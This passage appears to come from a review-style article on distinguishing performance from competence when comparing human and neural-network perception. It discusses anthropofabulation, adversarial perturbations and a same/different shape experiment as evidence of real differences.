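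*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists the framework among other researchers' work that complements its own recommendations, along with evidence that incidental task demands can hide what a model can do. Lepori and Firestone applied the framework to hearing, and one of their tests posed simple arithmetic problems in distorted speech that earlier researchers had called unintelligible. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* identifies a related bias, "anthropofabulation", in which critics score machines against an inflated idea of human competence. The long-held belief that people are immune to perturbations is a fair example of this bias.

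One objection to the distinction is that it can excuse any mismatch between people and networks. If people do not respond to a perturbation, a researcher can blame their eyes, the screen, their attention or the question they were asked, and still conclude that people and networks are alike underneath. A claim of hidden similarity has no content if no negative result can count against it.

Firestone argues that some differences remain after a fair test. He cites an experiment in which nine networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The networks easily learned to tell whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they performed at or near chance on sameness, which people find trivial. People's poorer eyesight cannot explain this gap, because people do better, and neither can a limited list of labels, because the only answers are "same" and "different". He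 concludes that the difference is real. Psychologists used the same reasoning to accept that chimpanzees lack human language, after one raised among people and taught sign language still failed to learn its grammar.

This answers the objection in principle, but it helps only if researchers say in advance which limits they will allow for and what result would count as a real difference. For adversarial perturbations, they have already allowed for the fixed list of labels, the influence of the original object and, in part, the blur of the eye. They cannot yet tailor the images to the human viewer, because no one can compute a perturbation on a person.
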